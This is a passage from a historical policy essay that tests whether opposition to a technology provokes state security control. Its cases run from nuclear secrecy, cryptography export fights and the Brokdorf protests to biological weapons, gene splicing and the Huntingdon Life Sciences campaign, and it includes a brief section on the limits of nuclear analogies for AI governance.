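The best-known test of the 1946 and 1954 secrecy rules came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland thought secrecy kept citizens from debating nuclear weapons properly. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* points out that he had no security clearance or access to restricted data. He based the article on public sources and interviews.

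In March a federal judge granted the government's request to stop publication. Such an order, called a prior restraint, forbids speech before it happens, and American courts rarely grant one. It lasted six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur on the same subject. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article. Physics Today asks whether officials had themselves leaked the secret by trying to suppress it, since their objections showed readers which parts of an amateur's account to take seriously.

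The episode partly fits the backlash argument, because critics of secrecy provoked state action against themselves. But Congress had created the power behind that action 33 years earlier for other reasons, and Morland only caused the government to use it. The government had no more control afterward than before. Because it dropped the case, no appeals court ever decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret from the moment they arise.

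### Cryptography: a letter and two secrecy orders

Until the 1970s the NSA had almost no competition at home in cryptography. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to. The two agree openly on a large prime number *p* and another number *g*. One of them picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder left after dividing gᵃ by *p*. The other picks a secret number *b* and sends the remainder for gᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and divides by *p* again. Both get the same remainder, that of gᵃᵇ, and use it as their key. An eavesdropper still has to work out *a* or *b* from the numbers sent, and for a large enough *p* nobody knew how to do that in a reasonable time.

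An internal NSA history, declassified in 2009, records that the agency regarded public-key cryptography as classified. Researchers at GCHQ, the agency's British counterpart, had found the same ideas a few years earlier, but GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997. This secrecy kept its own staff from publishing but did not stop two people in California from developing the idea independently.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional body that published Hellman's papers. He warned that a forthcoming conference might break the law on arms exports, which treated some cryptography as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. The IEEE went ahead with the conference, and the government did nothing. *Voluntary Restraints on Research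 with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers there so that the universities would back them in court. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) adds that the Stanford group first took advice from university counsel.

The next intervention was official. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and in October 1977 the university applied for a patent. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose the device's principles to anyone but federal agents, and told him he could go to prison for two years if he did. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who hoped to sell a cheap voice scrambler, received a similar order.

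The NSA was divided over Nicolai. According to a declassified agency history excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the research directorate and the directorate responsible for protecting American communications both opposed the order. One senior official said it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. The directorate for operations disagreed, and Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, decided to "err on the side of national security".

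Davida and Nicolai protested publicly. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that Nicolai's group got nowhere with lawyers and officials and then took their story to *Science*, which printed it on September 8, 1978. The Patent Office had already lifted the order on Davida's device in June, and it lifted the one on the scrambler in October. Publicity probably helped, though the doubts among the NSA's own staff must have made it easier to back down.

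### The Invention Secrecy Act

These orders came from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, passed a generation before the dispute. Congress had allowed secrecy orders on patents during both world wars. The Act made that power permanent, partly because a formal peace with Japan would otherwise have opened the wartime files.

*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) explains how the Patent Office issues secrecy orders. Staff compare each application with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the relevant agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the office must issue an order. The current list is classified. The most recent public list, from 1971, includes chemical warfare agents, solar generators and inflatable boats. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can petition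 against it and then appeal to the secretary of commerce, though they may not know why the agency picked their invention.

*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, concluded that the patent secrecy system worked "without peacetime philosophy or scrutiny". No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors had a right to compensation, but they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, although the main military patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders. An emergency that Truman proclaimed in December 1950, during the Korean War, had kept orders in force without yearly review until March 1979.

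The system has since grown. In the video *Your patent sucks*, patent attorney Hansen (2026) puts the number of orders in force at 6,543 and says that private inventors received 18 new ones in fiscal 2025. That total fits the official figures for the year before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces those figures, which show 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, after 356 new ones and 40 withdrawals. The agencies had imposed only 125 new orders in 2023 and 45 in 2020.

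"Secret" is too strong a word for some of these. Of the 356 orders, 145 were of a type meant for export-controlled technology. Orders of this type let the inventor use and share the invention more widely, as long as nobody exports it unlawfully. Private inventors received only 76 of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, and none in 2024. Still, the number of new orders rose almost eightfold in four years with no public campaign against any of the inventions, so security control can evidently expand without public opposition.

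### Voluntary review

After the embarrassments of 1978, the NSA relied more on persuasion and money. In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA encryption method. He warned that publishing their likely results would harm national security and proposed that both men talk to the NSA about funding. The NSF funded Adleman's work itself, but required him to report any results that might need classification and withhold them for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, refused this wording and negotiated another.

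Meanwhile the American Council on Education had set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, made up of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review of all papers on cryptography but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed. It recommended instead that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could suggest changes or delays, and an author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser. Authors did not have to follow the advice of either the agency or the panel.

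Davida, a member, voted against voluntary review because he feared it would lead to compulsory review. By 1982, Wallerstein reports, the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and both disagreements ended amicably. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would one day slip through.

Inman also made a prediction close to the backlash argument. In a speech in January 1982, by then as deputy director of the CIA, he warned scientists that if they did not accept voluntary limits, public anger over lost technology would lead Congress to impose harsher ones. Congress never did so for cryptography papers, and the compulsory system that he and Davida had both expected, for opposite reasons, did not arrive. In 1985 President Reagan issued a directive that basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the exceptions should be controlled through classification.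 This does not prove Inman wrong, since many researchers did cooperate.

### Clipper, Zimmermann and Bernstein

The dispute returned in the 1990s, when personal computers had become fast enough for anyone to use strong encryption. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone chip that encrypted calls with a secret NSA algorithm. Two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Civil liberties groups, cryptographers and technology companies opposed it. Foreigners in particular had no reason to buy a telephone whose key the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people outside the government ever bought a telephone with the chip.

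Philip Zimmermann, a Colorado programmer who had earlier campaigned against nuclear weapons, had already given away an alternative, his encryption program PGP. He rushed to release it in June 1991 because a Senate bill urged makers of communications systems to ensure that the government could read messages. Copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years for possible illegal export of a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. An attempt to extend state control had made the technology spread sooner, the reverse of what the backlash argument describes.

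Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export license. He sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that computer source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. Two of three appeals judges agreed in May 1999. The full court withdrew their opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In a similar suit by Philip Karn, a judge in Washington upheld the State Department's ban on exporting encryption code on a disk, even though the department had let Karn export a printed book containing the same code.

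The export rules were becoming hard to defend. For years companies could freely export encryption software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the more lenient Commerce Department, and companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to work on a means of government access. A 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to guess than a 40-bit one, but in 1998 campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in less than three days. In January 2000 the administration allowed companies to export mass-market encryption of any strength after a single review, and let programmers post public source code once they had notified the government.

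After losing the public argument over encryption, the NSA continued its efforts in secret, where critics could not challenge them. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed a program to weaken commercial encryption products and standards.

### Did dissent bring the agencies in?

Scientists' opposition clearly did not push atomic energy into state security control. The War Department's draft bill shows what officials intended before the scientists organized, evidence that securitization theorists usually lack. The draft would have given the military more influence than the law Congress passed. If the physicists had stayed quiet, Congress would probably have passed something close to the draft within weeks.

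The NSA had been interested in cryptography since the agency was founded. Researchers provoked it in 1977 by publishing and applying for a patent, not by protesting. Hellman had publicly criticized the government's encryption standard as too weak, which annoyed people in the intelligence agencies, so irritation with a critic may have played a part in Meyer's letter. The secrecy orders can be explained without such irritation, and Davida became a campaigner because he had received one.

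The third premise, that the response reaches the technology, holds in both cases, but this doesn't support the argument, because officials targeted the technology from the start and any measures against critics came later. The fourth premise, that the state would not have taken control anyway, fails for atomic energy and mostly fails for cryptography, where the state tried to take control and was defeated. In both disputes, open pressure from experts either reduced security control or made no difference to it. But the government needed these experts' skills, so their success doesn't show how officials would respond to a crowd or a bomb threat.

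### Why cryptography escaped

Materials account for much of the difference between the two cases. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which in 1945 came only from huge government-built plants. The state could control the technology by owning the material, even if the physics leaked. Encryption needs only a computer and a few pages of instructions.

The Army released a general account of the bomb project in August 1945, but it chose what to include and kept the engineering secret. The NSA, by contrast, learned of the Stanford group's work at about the same time as everybody else. Secrecy orders and export licenses came too late to hide the central ideas.

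Commercial demand is the only explanation for the loosening of controls that fits both technologies. No company had an atomic business to lose in 1946, but by 1954 several wanted one, and Congress loosened the law on power reactors while keeping weapons design secret. In the 1990s American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who could offer stronger encryption, and the government relaxed its export rules. Scientists had argued for openness in both fields for years, but they had much more success once companies had a financial interest in it.

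The courts had a limited effect. They let the government block an article in *The Progressive* for six months, and the ruling in Bernstein's favor never became a binding precedent. But the risk of losing such a case probably encouraged the government to accept weaker rules.

Atomic energy also posed a much greater danger than cryptography. In 1946 legislators had just seen two bombs devastate Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Strong encryption could hide a terrorist's messages, but nobody expected it to cause destruction on that scale.

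### The limits of the nuclear analogy

People who write about AI policy cite the atomic example far more readily than cryptography. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the nuclear analogy. Critics say that AI and nuclear technology are too different, but Hatz replies that many authors draw concepts or warnings from nuclear history, which does not require the technologies to be alike. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, draws a warning from the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its extraordinary security. He concludes that a similar AI project would also leak its key ideas, leaving it little time to work on safety before its rivals caught up.

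The analogy between nuclear technology and AI is strongest on rivalry between states and on physical inputs. A few firms make the most advanced computer chips, and developers of the largest AI systems need them in great numbers, so governments can restrict chips somewhat as they restrict uranium. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. And unlike anything in the nuclear world, a trained AI model is a file that others can copy once somebody releases or steals it, and run on far less hardware than it took to make.

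The comparison between atomic energy and AI is weakest on ownership. The American state had built the bomb and owned everything connected with it before the public debate began. Private companies develop AI and sell it to many customers, which is much closer to how encryption was in the 1990s. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to make officials agree about the danger.

Cryptography is also an imperfect guide to AI. Zimmermann could write PGP at home, but training a leading AI model takes data centers that cost billions of dollars. AI seems to combine the two cases, because a state could take over the expensive training stage but would struggle to recall the cheap product. If so, security control might be tight around the few largest projects but quite ineffective against models already in circulation.

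The dissenters also differ in what they want from the state, and this difference matters most for the backlash argument. The physicists of 1945 and the cryptographers of 1977 wanted the state to leave their work alone, while many of the scientists who now warn about AI want it to intervene. Government control weakened when the earlier groups succeeded, but it will grow by design if AI's critics do. They will then have to prevent a repeat of what happened to McMahon's bill, which was meant to restrain the technology and within eight months became a law that kept it secret.

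## Mass protest: nuclear power, biological weapons and gene splicing

A crowd has less to bargain with than physicists whose skills the government needs, and officials can send the police against protesters. In the 1970s, large and mostly peaceful crowds opposed nuclear power in Western Europe and the United States. Far fewer people took to the streets over American biological weapons and gene splicing, where pressure came mainly through newspapers, Congress and one city council. The American government ran the biological weapons program itself, whereas it licensed the country's reactors and paid for much of the country's gene research.

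### The "atomic state"

An ordinary reactor runs on uranium and leaves some plutonium in its spent fuel. In the early 1970s the nuclear industry planned to separate this plutonium and use it as fuel, first in ordinary reactors and later in fast breeders, which make more plutonium than they consume. Critics called this a plutonium economy. They worried because plutonium can also be used in bombs, and large amounts of it would be moving between factories.

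*Policing Plutonium* (Ayres, 1975) examined how guarding plutonium would affect civil liberties in the United States. Spent fuel is so radioactive that thieves can hardly touch it, but plutonium separated from it is easier to steal, so the government would have to watch people, starting with the industry's own workers. In 1974 Congress had allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to investigate their "character, associations, and loyalty". A plutonium plant in Oklahoma was already giving its workers lie detector tests, with questions about union membership and "anti-nuclear activities".

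Ayres expected agents to infiltrate groups that might steal plutonium, as a report to the commission had recommended, and to tap their telephones. He doubted that judges would object, since they had refused none of 816 requests for wiretap warrants in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972. After a successful theft, the police might search a whole city without proper warrants, and the government might declare martial law. Each measure would look reasonable once plutonium was in circulation. Ayres therefore wanted the country to weigh the loss of liberty before deciding to use the fuel.

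A British Royal Commission chaired by Sir Brian Flowers, a nuclear physicist who supported nuclear power, reached a similar view in September 1976. In Flowers (1976), *Concerns About the "Plutonium Economy"*, a set of extracts from the commission's report, the commissioners argue that an effective security service would have to infiltrate organizations and monitor nuclear employees and members of the public. They found it remarkable that they had seen no unease about this in any official document. They added that they were describing what the position "might become within the next fifty years", not Britain in 1976.

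Robert Jungk, an Austrian writer on the future of technology, extended the argument from plutonium to the whole nuclear industry. According to the Robert Jungk Bibliothek's *Robert Jungk's Stand Against Nuclear Energy*, he coined the term "atomic state" in February 1977 at a rally against a planned power station at Brokdorf, in northern Germany, and published a book with that title the same year. He predicted that fear of terrorism and accidents would lead industrial states to combine all their data on citizens into one warning and control system.

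Ayres, Flowers and Jungk offered a rival to the backlash argument. They thought that a dangerous material would bring in the police even if the public stayed quiet. If they were right, the backlash argument's fourth premise, that the state would not have taken control anyway, fails for nuclear power. They also treated the prospect of security control as a reason to oppose the technology early, while campaigners on AI mostly cite it as a reason to avoid violence.

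### Armed constables and a bugged manager

Britain armed its civil nuclear guards before Flowers reported, and before the country had a mass movement against nuclear power. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, told the House of Commons that terrorists might try to seize plutonium or highly enriched uranium. His proposal, which appears in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, was limited. It would let the Atomic Energy Authority's own constables carry guns without individual certificates, and use their police powers more than 15 miles from a site when escorting nuclear material or trying to recover it. Benn left out ordinary power stations because the fuel there was either harmless or too radioactive for thieves to move.

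Lord Shepherd, who introduced the bill in the House of Lords, named the four sites that held significant quantities of these materials. Neither he nor Benn mentioned protesters as a reason for the change. Both pointed out that armed guards already protected the same materials when they were meant for weapons. The Atomic Energy Authority (Special Constables) Act 1976 therefore extended a military precaution to civilian plutonium. This was a mild form of security control, and it was not a response to public opposition.

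Members of both houses worried about oversight. One complained that the House would not see the standing orders governing the use of weapons. In the Lords, the opposition's speaker objected that the constables answered to the Atomic Energy Authority, and through it to the energy secretary, who would not normally take questions about their conduct (Hansard, 1976). Twenty-nine years later, Potter (2005) reported in *Civil Nuclear Constabulary replaces UKAEA police* that the force had separated from the Authority and now answered to an independent police authority. Its armed officers have since taken over guarding power stations too.

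The wide public debate that Flowers wanted was slow to start. The Commons debated his report in December 1977 only because a backbencher had won by lot the right to choose a subject, and Hansard (1977) records the backbencher's complaint that neither the government nor the opposition had arranged a debate. Before approving a new reprocessing plant at Windscale, the government did hold a long public inquiry that year, at which opponents could question the industry's witnesses.

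Klaus Traube's case in West Germany came much closer to what Jungk feared. Traube ran the fast breeder program at Interatom, a reactor builder. Time reported that domestic intelligence agents tapping the phone of a lawyer with radical clients noticed her conversations with Traube. They learned that he had spent ten days on holiday in 1975 with Hans-Joachim Klein, who four months later took part in an armed raid on oil ministers in Vienna. Soon after the raid, agents broke into Traube's house, photographed his letters and planted a microphone. They found no evidence against him and removed the microphone two months later.

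Interatom dismissed Traube in February 1976, after the agents told the company about his friends. He demanded an investigation and received a letter that cleared him, but he did not get his job back. The public heard nothing until early 1977, when someone gave the whole file to the magazine *Der Spiegel*. Werner Maihofer, the interior minister, said that the constitution allowed such a break-in to prevent imminent danger, and that terrorists had tried to enter French nuclear sites three times in 1975. Jungk replied that Germany was already on the way to a state in which "everything must be protected and everyone watched".

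The affair supports part of Jungk's case. Agents secretly searched an innocent man's home because of his work and his friends, years before Germany had anything like a plutonium economy. But West German intelligence watched many people with suspected links to terrorists in those years, so it might have bugged someone in another industry who had the same friends. Traube was also not a protester at the time. According to the Robert Jungk Bibliothek, he had begun to doubt nuclear power in the early 1970s but was still in charge of building a reactor. Nuclear Heritage Network's *Klaus Traube* dates his open opposition to 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

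### Brokdorf and the right to assemble

West German officials treated protest at nuclear building sites as a security matter. *Politics of the "Nuclear State"*, an account by opponents of nuclear power in the radical American newspaper *Fifth Estate*, reported that in 1977 the authorities banned a march at Brokdorf and sent 5,000 police to another site at Grohnde. It added that opponents risked exclusion from public jobs, which in West Germany included teaching and work on the railways.

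The largest confrontation came at Brokdorf in 1981. Citizens' groups called a demonstration for February 28. Five days earlier, the local authority banned all meetings in an area of about 210 square kilometers, although the organizers had not yet given formal notice. Some 50,000 people came anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *European youth have their riot of the week* put the police force at 10,500 and called it the largest in West German history. NZPA-Reuter's *50,000 protest against N-plant* put it at about 15,000, including companies of the paramilitary border guard, and reported injuries to about 80 demonstrators and 37 police officers.

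A lower court approved a narrower ban, but a higher court restored the full one. Some of the organizers then took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court and partly won. In *BVerfGE 69, 315* (1985), known as the Brokdorf decision, the judges ruled that the higher court had gone too far. They described the freedom to demonstrate as an early warning system for a democracy, because demonstrations let politicians see where discontent is building up between elections.

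The judges also held that when most demonstrators come to protest peacefully, they keep their constitutional protection even if a minority riots. Otherwise a few violent people could make everybody else's demonstration unlawful, and the authorities could ban almost any large protest, since there are nearly always reports that some participants plan trouble. A demonstration has no such protection if its organizers and their followers intend violence. Before officials can ban a mainly peaceful demonstration in advance, they must show that violence is highly likely and try milder measures, including cooperation with the organizers.

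The court accepted something close to the backlash argument. It wrote that defense against violence "triggers measures limiting freedom" and that violent demonstrators harm their own goals. But its rules made it harder for officials to use the violence of a few as grounds for silencing the rest, which suggests that a backlash depends partly on the law.

The police also contributed to the violence, which Doering-Manteuffel, Greiner and Lepsius (2015), in *Der Brokdorf-Beschluss des Bundesverfassungsgerichts 1985*, argue grew partly because officers held an authoritarian idea of order from the early twentieth century. In their view, the ruling let protest groups find a place within the constitutional order, while militants who refused to do so put themselves clearly outside it. Parliament was stricter than the court, and the Christian Science Monitor's *West Germany affirms right of citizens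 to demonstrate peacefully* noted that a tough new law against violence at protests would now face judicial review.

### What protest changed and what it left alone

The security measures of this period had different causes and different targets.

| Measure | What prompted it | Whom or what it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| American vetting law, 1974 | Fear of plutonium theft | Nuclear workers |
| British Act, 1976 | Fear of terrorism and theft | Plutonium stores and convoys |
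| Bugging of Traube, 1976 | His friendship with Klein | One manager |
| Brokdorf ban, 1981 | Expected violence at a demonstration | Demonstrators |
| West German protest law, 1985 | Violence at demonstrations | Demonstrators |

Protest led officials to restrict demonstrators, but the German reactors stayed under the same civilian licensing law. Officials tightened control of plutonium and the people who handled it because they feared thieves and terrorists. The United States may have followed the same pattern, with security agencies monitoring critics but not taking charge of the industry. Campaigners alleged in Fifth Estate's *Nukes and Civil Liberties* that the FBI and CIA had begun to monitor local anti-nuclear groups.

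Germany eventually abandoned nuclear power through ordinary politics. Protesters occupied a site at Wyhl in 1975, and the utility never built its plant there. Marth's *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder* traces the project behind the Kalkar fast breeder reactor back to 1960. The reactor was complete by the mid-1980s but never started up, and the government abandoned it in 1991. DW's *40 years of German anti-nuclear action* credits the protests with giving rise to the Green Party. The Greens entered the national government in 1998, and a law to phase out nuclear power followed in 2002. A later government extended the reactors' operating lives, then reversed the extension after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

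Protest was only one cause of nuclear power's decline in Germany. Utilities there had stopped ordering reactors by the early 1980s, partly because of cost, and the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima persuaded people whom the demonstrations had not. Brokdorf opened in 1986 despite the protests there and ran until the end of 2021. However much the protesters contributed to the decline, they did not cause the army or the intelligence services to take over nuclear power.

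The fifty years that Flowers had in mind ended in 2026 without a plutonium economy on the scale he described. In 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, mainly because India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Britain and Germany gave up their fast breeders in the 1990s. The worst predictions of Ayres and Flowers remain largely untested because they depended on a fuel cycle that most countries abandoned.

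France provides a partial test of Ayres's predictions, because it has used recycled plutonium in ordinary reactors since 1987. It keeps many details of plutonium transport secret and stations special police units at its power stations. In 2015, after Greenpeace activists had repeatedly entered nuclear sites, parliament raised the penalties for doing so. Plutonium has not led to mass searches or martial law there. But no one in France is known to have stolen enough of it to make a bomb, and Ayres expected the harshest measures only after a theft.

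### The sheep at Dugway and Nixon's decision

The US Army had developed biological weapons in secret since the Second World War, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The program was already fully classified, centralized and under military control, so public opposition could only help to push the military out.

In March 1968 an Army aircraft released VX, a nerve agent, during a test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Within days about 6,000 sheep were dead or dying in nearby valleys. The Army compensated the ranchers but did not accept responsibility. VX is a chemical weapon, but newspapers and politicians usually discussed chemical and biological weapons together, so the scandal damaged both.

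In 1967 about 5,000 scientists signed a petition asking President Johnson to review US policy on chemical and biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, also lobbied officials privately for years. In February 1969 Richard McCarthy, a congressman from Buffalo, saw a television program about the weapons and asked the Army for a briefing. Its answers did not satisfy him, and he began a campaign. That spring he helped publicize an Army plan to carry old chemical weapons across the country by train and dump them at sea. In July a leak of nerve agent on the Japanese island of Okinawa exposed about two dozen Americans and revealed that the United States stored chemical weapons there.

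In November 1969 Congress responded with a law that restricted open-air testing and transport of chemical and biological weapons and required the Pentagon to report its spending on them. On November 25 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. He ordered the military to dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defense, such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

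Nixon had good military reasons for giving up biological weapons. Infected soldiers may take days to fall ill, the wind can carry germs the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. His scientific advisers also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, asked for a review in April 1969 partly because he doubted that the weapons were worth defending in Congress. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making them, and trials in the Pacific had suggested that the weapons could work over large areas.

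Public pressure probably explains why the White House held a full review in 1969, the first in well over a decade, but military judgment better explains which weapons it gave up. Nerve agents had killed the sheep, leaked on Okinawa and been carried on the trains, yet Nixon kept chemical weapons and promised only not to use them first. He gave up biological weapons, which had caused no public scandal on that scale. If public anger alone had decided the matter, he would more likely have done the reverse.

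An international treaty banning biological weapons was agreed in 1972. The Army destroyed its stocks by 1973, and part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research center. Oversight was still necessary, because in 1975 a Senate committee found that CIA officers had kept a small store of toxins despite Nixon's order. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly expanded its own program. It had no one like McCarthy, no free press and no independent legislature to expose the program.

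### Gene splicing, from Asilomar to Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some of them soon worried about what they might create. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would splice in DNA from viruses that might cause cancer. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines. As far as anyone knows, laboratories respected the pause.

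About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They agreed that most gene-splicing work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Physical precautions included sealed cabinets and filtered air. As a biological precaution, researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so an accidental release would do little harm. The organizers left biological warfare off the agenda, which made agreement easier, but as a result the participants planned only for accidents and not for misuse.

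NIH published its guidelines in June 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments. NIH could enforce them because a university that broke them might lose its grants. Private companies, which took no NIH money, did not have to comply.

Wider opposition began as the scientists were finishing their rules. Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments, and some of its own biologists objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had fought the university before, called public hearings. In July 1976 the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. It also appointed a board of residents to advise it. The members included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business, but nobody who worked with spliced DNA.

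The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The council made this recommendation law in February, covering private companies as well as universities. The residents had asked for more oversight than the experts had, but did not ask for a ban. The law did not drive the industry away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology.

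Congress considered more than a dozen bills on gene splicing in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Scientists lobbied hard against new federal rules, and new evidence suggested that the early fears had been too great. Some of it came from Fort Detrick, where researchers used a high-security building from the old weapons program to test whether spliced bacteria could spread a virus to mice. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979.

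No security agency took control of gene splicing during this dispute. One reason is probably Nixon's decision to end the Army's offensive biological weapons program, which had closed by 1974. A few years earlier, that large program could have used the technique, and officers would have had an argument for making the results secret. The government later imposed security rules on work with dangerous pathogens, but not because of the fears of the 1970s.

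### How far the five premises held

Security agencies clearly treated opposition to German nuclear power as a security matter, so the backlash argument's first premise held there. The second premise, consent, held only in part, because Parliament passed a harsher protest law but the Constitutional Court rejected the broadest ban. The argument failed at the third premise because the response targeted the demonstrators rather than the reactors. The bans did weaken oversight for a time, since demonstrating is one way outsiders hold officials accountable. With gene splicing, the argument failed at the first premise. With biological weapons, military control came decades before the opposition, and public pressure worked against that control.

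Civilian regulation was possible because civilian bodies already controlled something that developers needed. NIH controlled research funding, Cambridge had authority over public health, and German courts could suspend a reactor's license, as they did at Brokdorf for several years. Opponents could ask these bodies for conditions or delays as well as bans. The physicists of 1945 had no civilian regulator to appeal to, and the government owned the whole atomic enterprise.

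Weak military interest also helped. West Germany had renounced nuclear weapons in 1954, so its power stations had no military customer. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to the American arsenal, and by the time of the Asilomar conference the Army had no offensive program that needed gene splicing.

Access to courts and regulators seems to have affected whether protesters got what they wanted, but France shows that it doesn't explain why peaceful protest did not lead to security control of the technology. French opponents of nuclear power had little chance of stopping a reactor in court, and the voting system gave the Greens few seats. In July 1977, as the Robert Jungk Bibliothek recounts, a police grenade killed a young physicist at a demonstration against the Superphénix fast breeder at Creys-Malville. The reactor went ahead and operated, with long interruptions, until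 the late 1990s. Yet the French government did not respond to the protests by putting its power stations under military command. Armed attacks, such as those on the Lemóniz plant in Spain, are a separate test of whether opposition leads to security control.

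## Threats and sabotage: laboratories, crop trials and a nuclear plant

The LessWrong post warns about violence in particular, so campaigns that used threats, sabotage or killing are the best tests of its warning. Three targets of such campaigns in Western Europe have long enough histories to be useful: laboratories that test products on animals, field trials of genetically modified (GM) crops, and the Lemóniz nuclear plant in the Basque Country.

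### Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company, tested drugs, pesticides and other products for its customers on about 75,000 animals a year. In 1997 a television program broadcast secret footage of its staff hitting dogs, and the government threatened to withdraw the company's license unless it improved. Two years later activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), which aimed to close the company by driving away the businesses it depended on. The campaign combined lawful protest with intimidation and violence.

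The campaign frightened investors and banks. IR Impact's *That sinking feeling* (2001) reported that hundreds of shareholders sold their shares, and that protesters came to the home of a 70-year-old pensioner who had kept his. When no commercial bank would serve the company, the trade department let it use one of the department's accounts at the Bank of England. According to The Independent's *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company*, the Bank normally dealt only with government departments and commercial banks, and the account would handle more than £100 million a year in receipts and payments. The Independent reported that activists then promised to leave the Bank's staff alone.

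In 2002 the company's insurance broker withdrew after protests outside its offices, and the government arranged insurance too. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Huntingdon bail-out* called this the first time the British state had insured a commercial firm, apart from cover against terrorism. In a written answer in Hansard, the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, justified both steps by citing the company's "exceptional circumstances".

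A minister justified these exceptional measures by naming a threat, so they meet much of the Copenhagen definition of securitization. But he named the activists as the threat and a lawful business as the thing to protect. Ministers could have used the bank account as leverage over what Huntingdon tested or published, but there is no sign that they did. The company stayed in private hands, under the same civilian inspectors as before.

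### New crimes and long sentences

In 2001 Parliament also gave the police more power to act against threatening letters and emails, and let company directors at risk of violence keep their home addresses off the public register. IR Impact described a continuing debate about how to protect companies and shareholders without making business less transparent.

The Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 created two offenses that applied only to animal research. The first was committing or threatening certain unlawful acts to make a supplier or customer stop dealing with a research organization. The second was threatening anyone connected with such an organization. Each carried up to five years in prison. The unlawful acts included some civil wrongs, such as trespass, that do not normally carry a prison sentence.

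The longest sentences, however, were for conspiracy to blackmail, which was a crime long before the campaign began. In January 2009 a judge jailed seven people linked to SHAC for between four and eleven years on that charge. American prosecutors also used an existing law, and in March 2006 a New Jersey jury convicted SHAC's American branch and six activists under a 1992 statute. Congress still passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act that November, which extended protection to people and businesses connected with an animal enterprise. The Act exempts peaceful picketing and other protected speech, but civil liberties groups feared that adding the word "terrorism" to the title would scare lawful protesters. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed charges under the Act against four Californians because prosecutors had not specified what the four had allegedly done.

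SHAC closed in 2014. Huntingdon outlived it and merged into a larger company the following year.

### Laboratories hide, then open up

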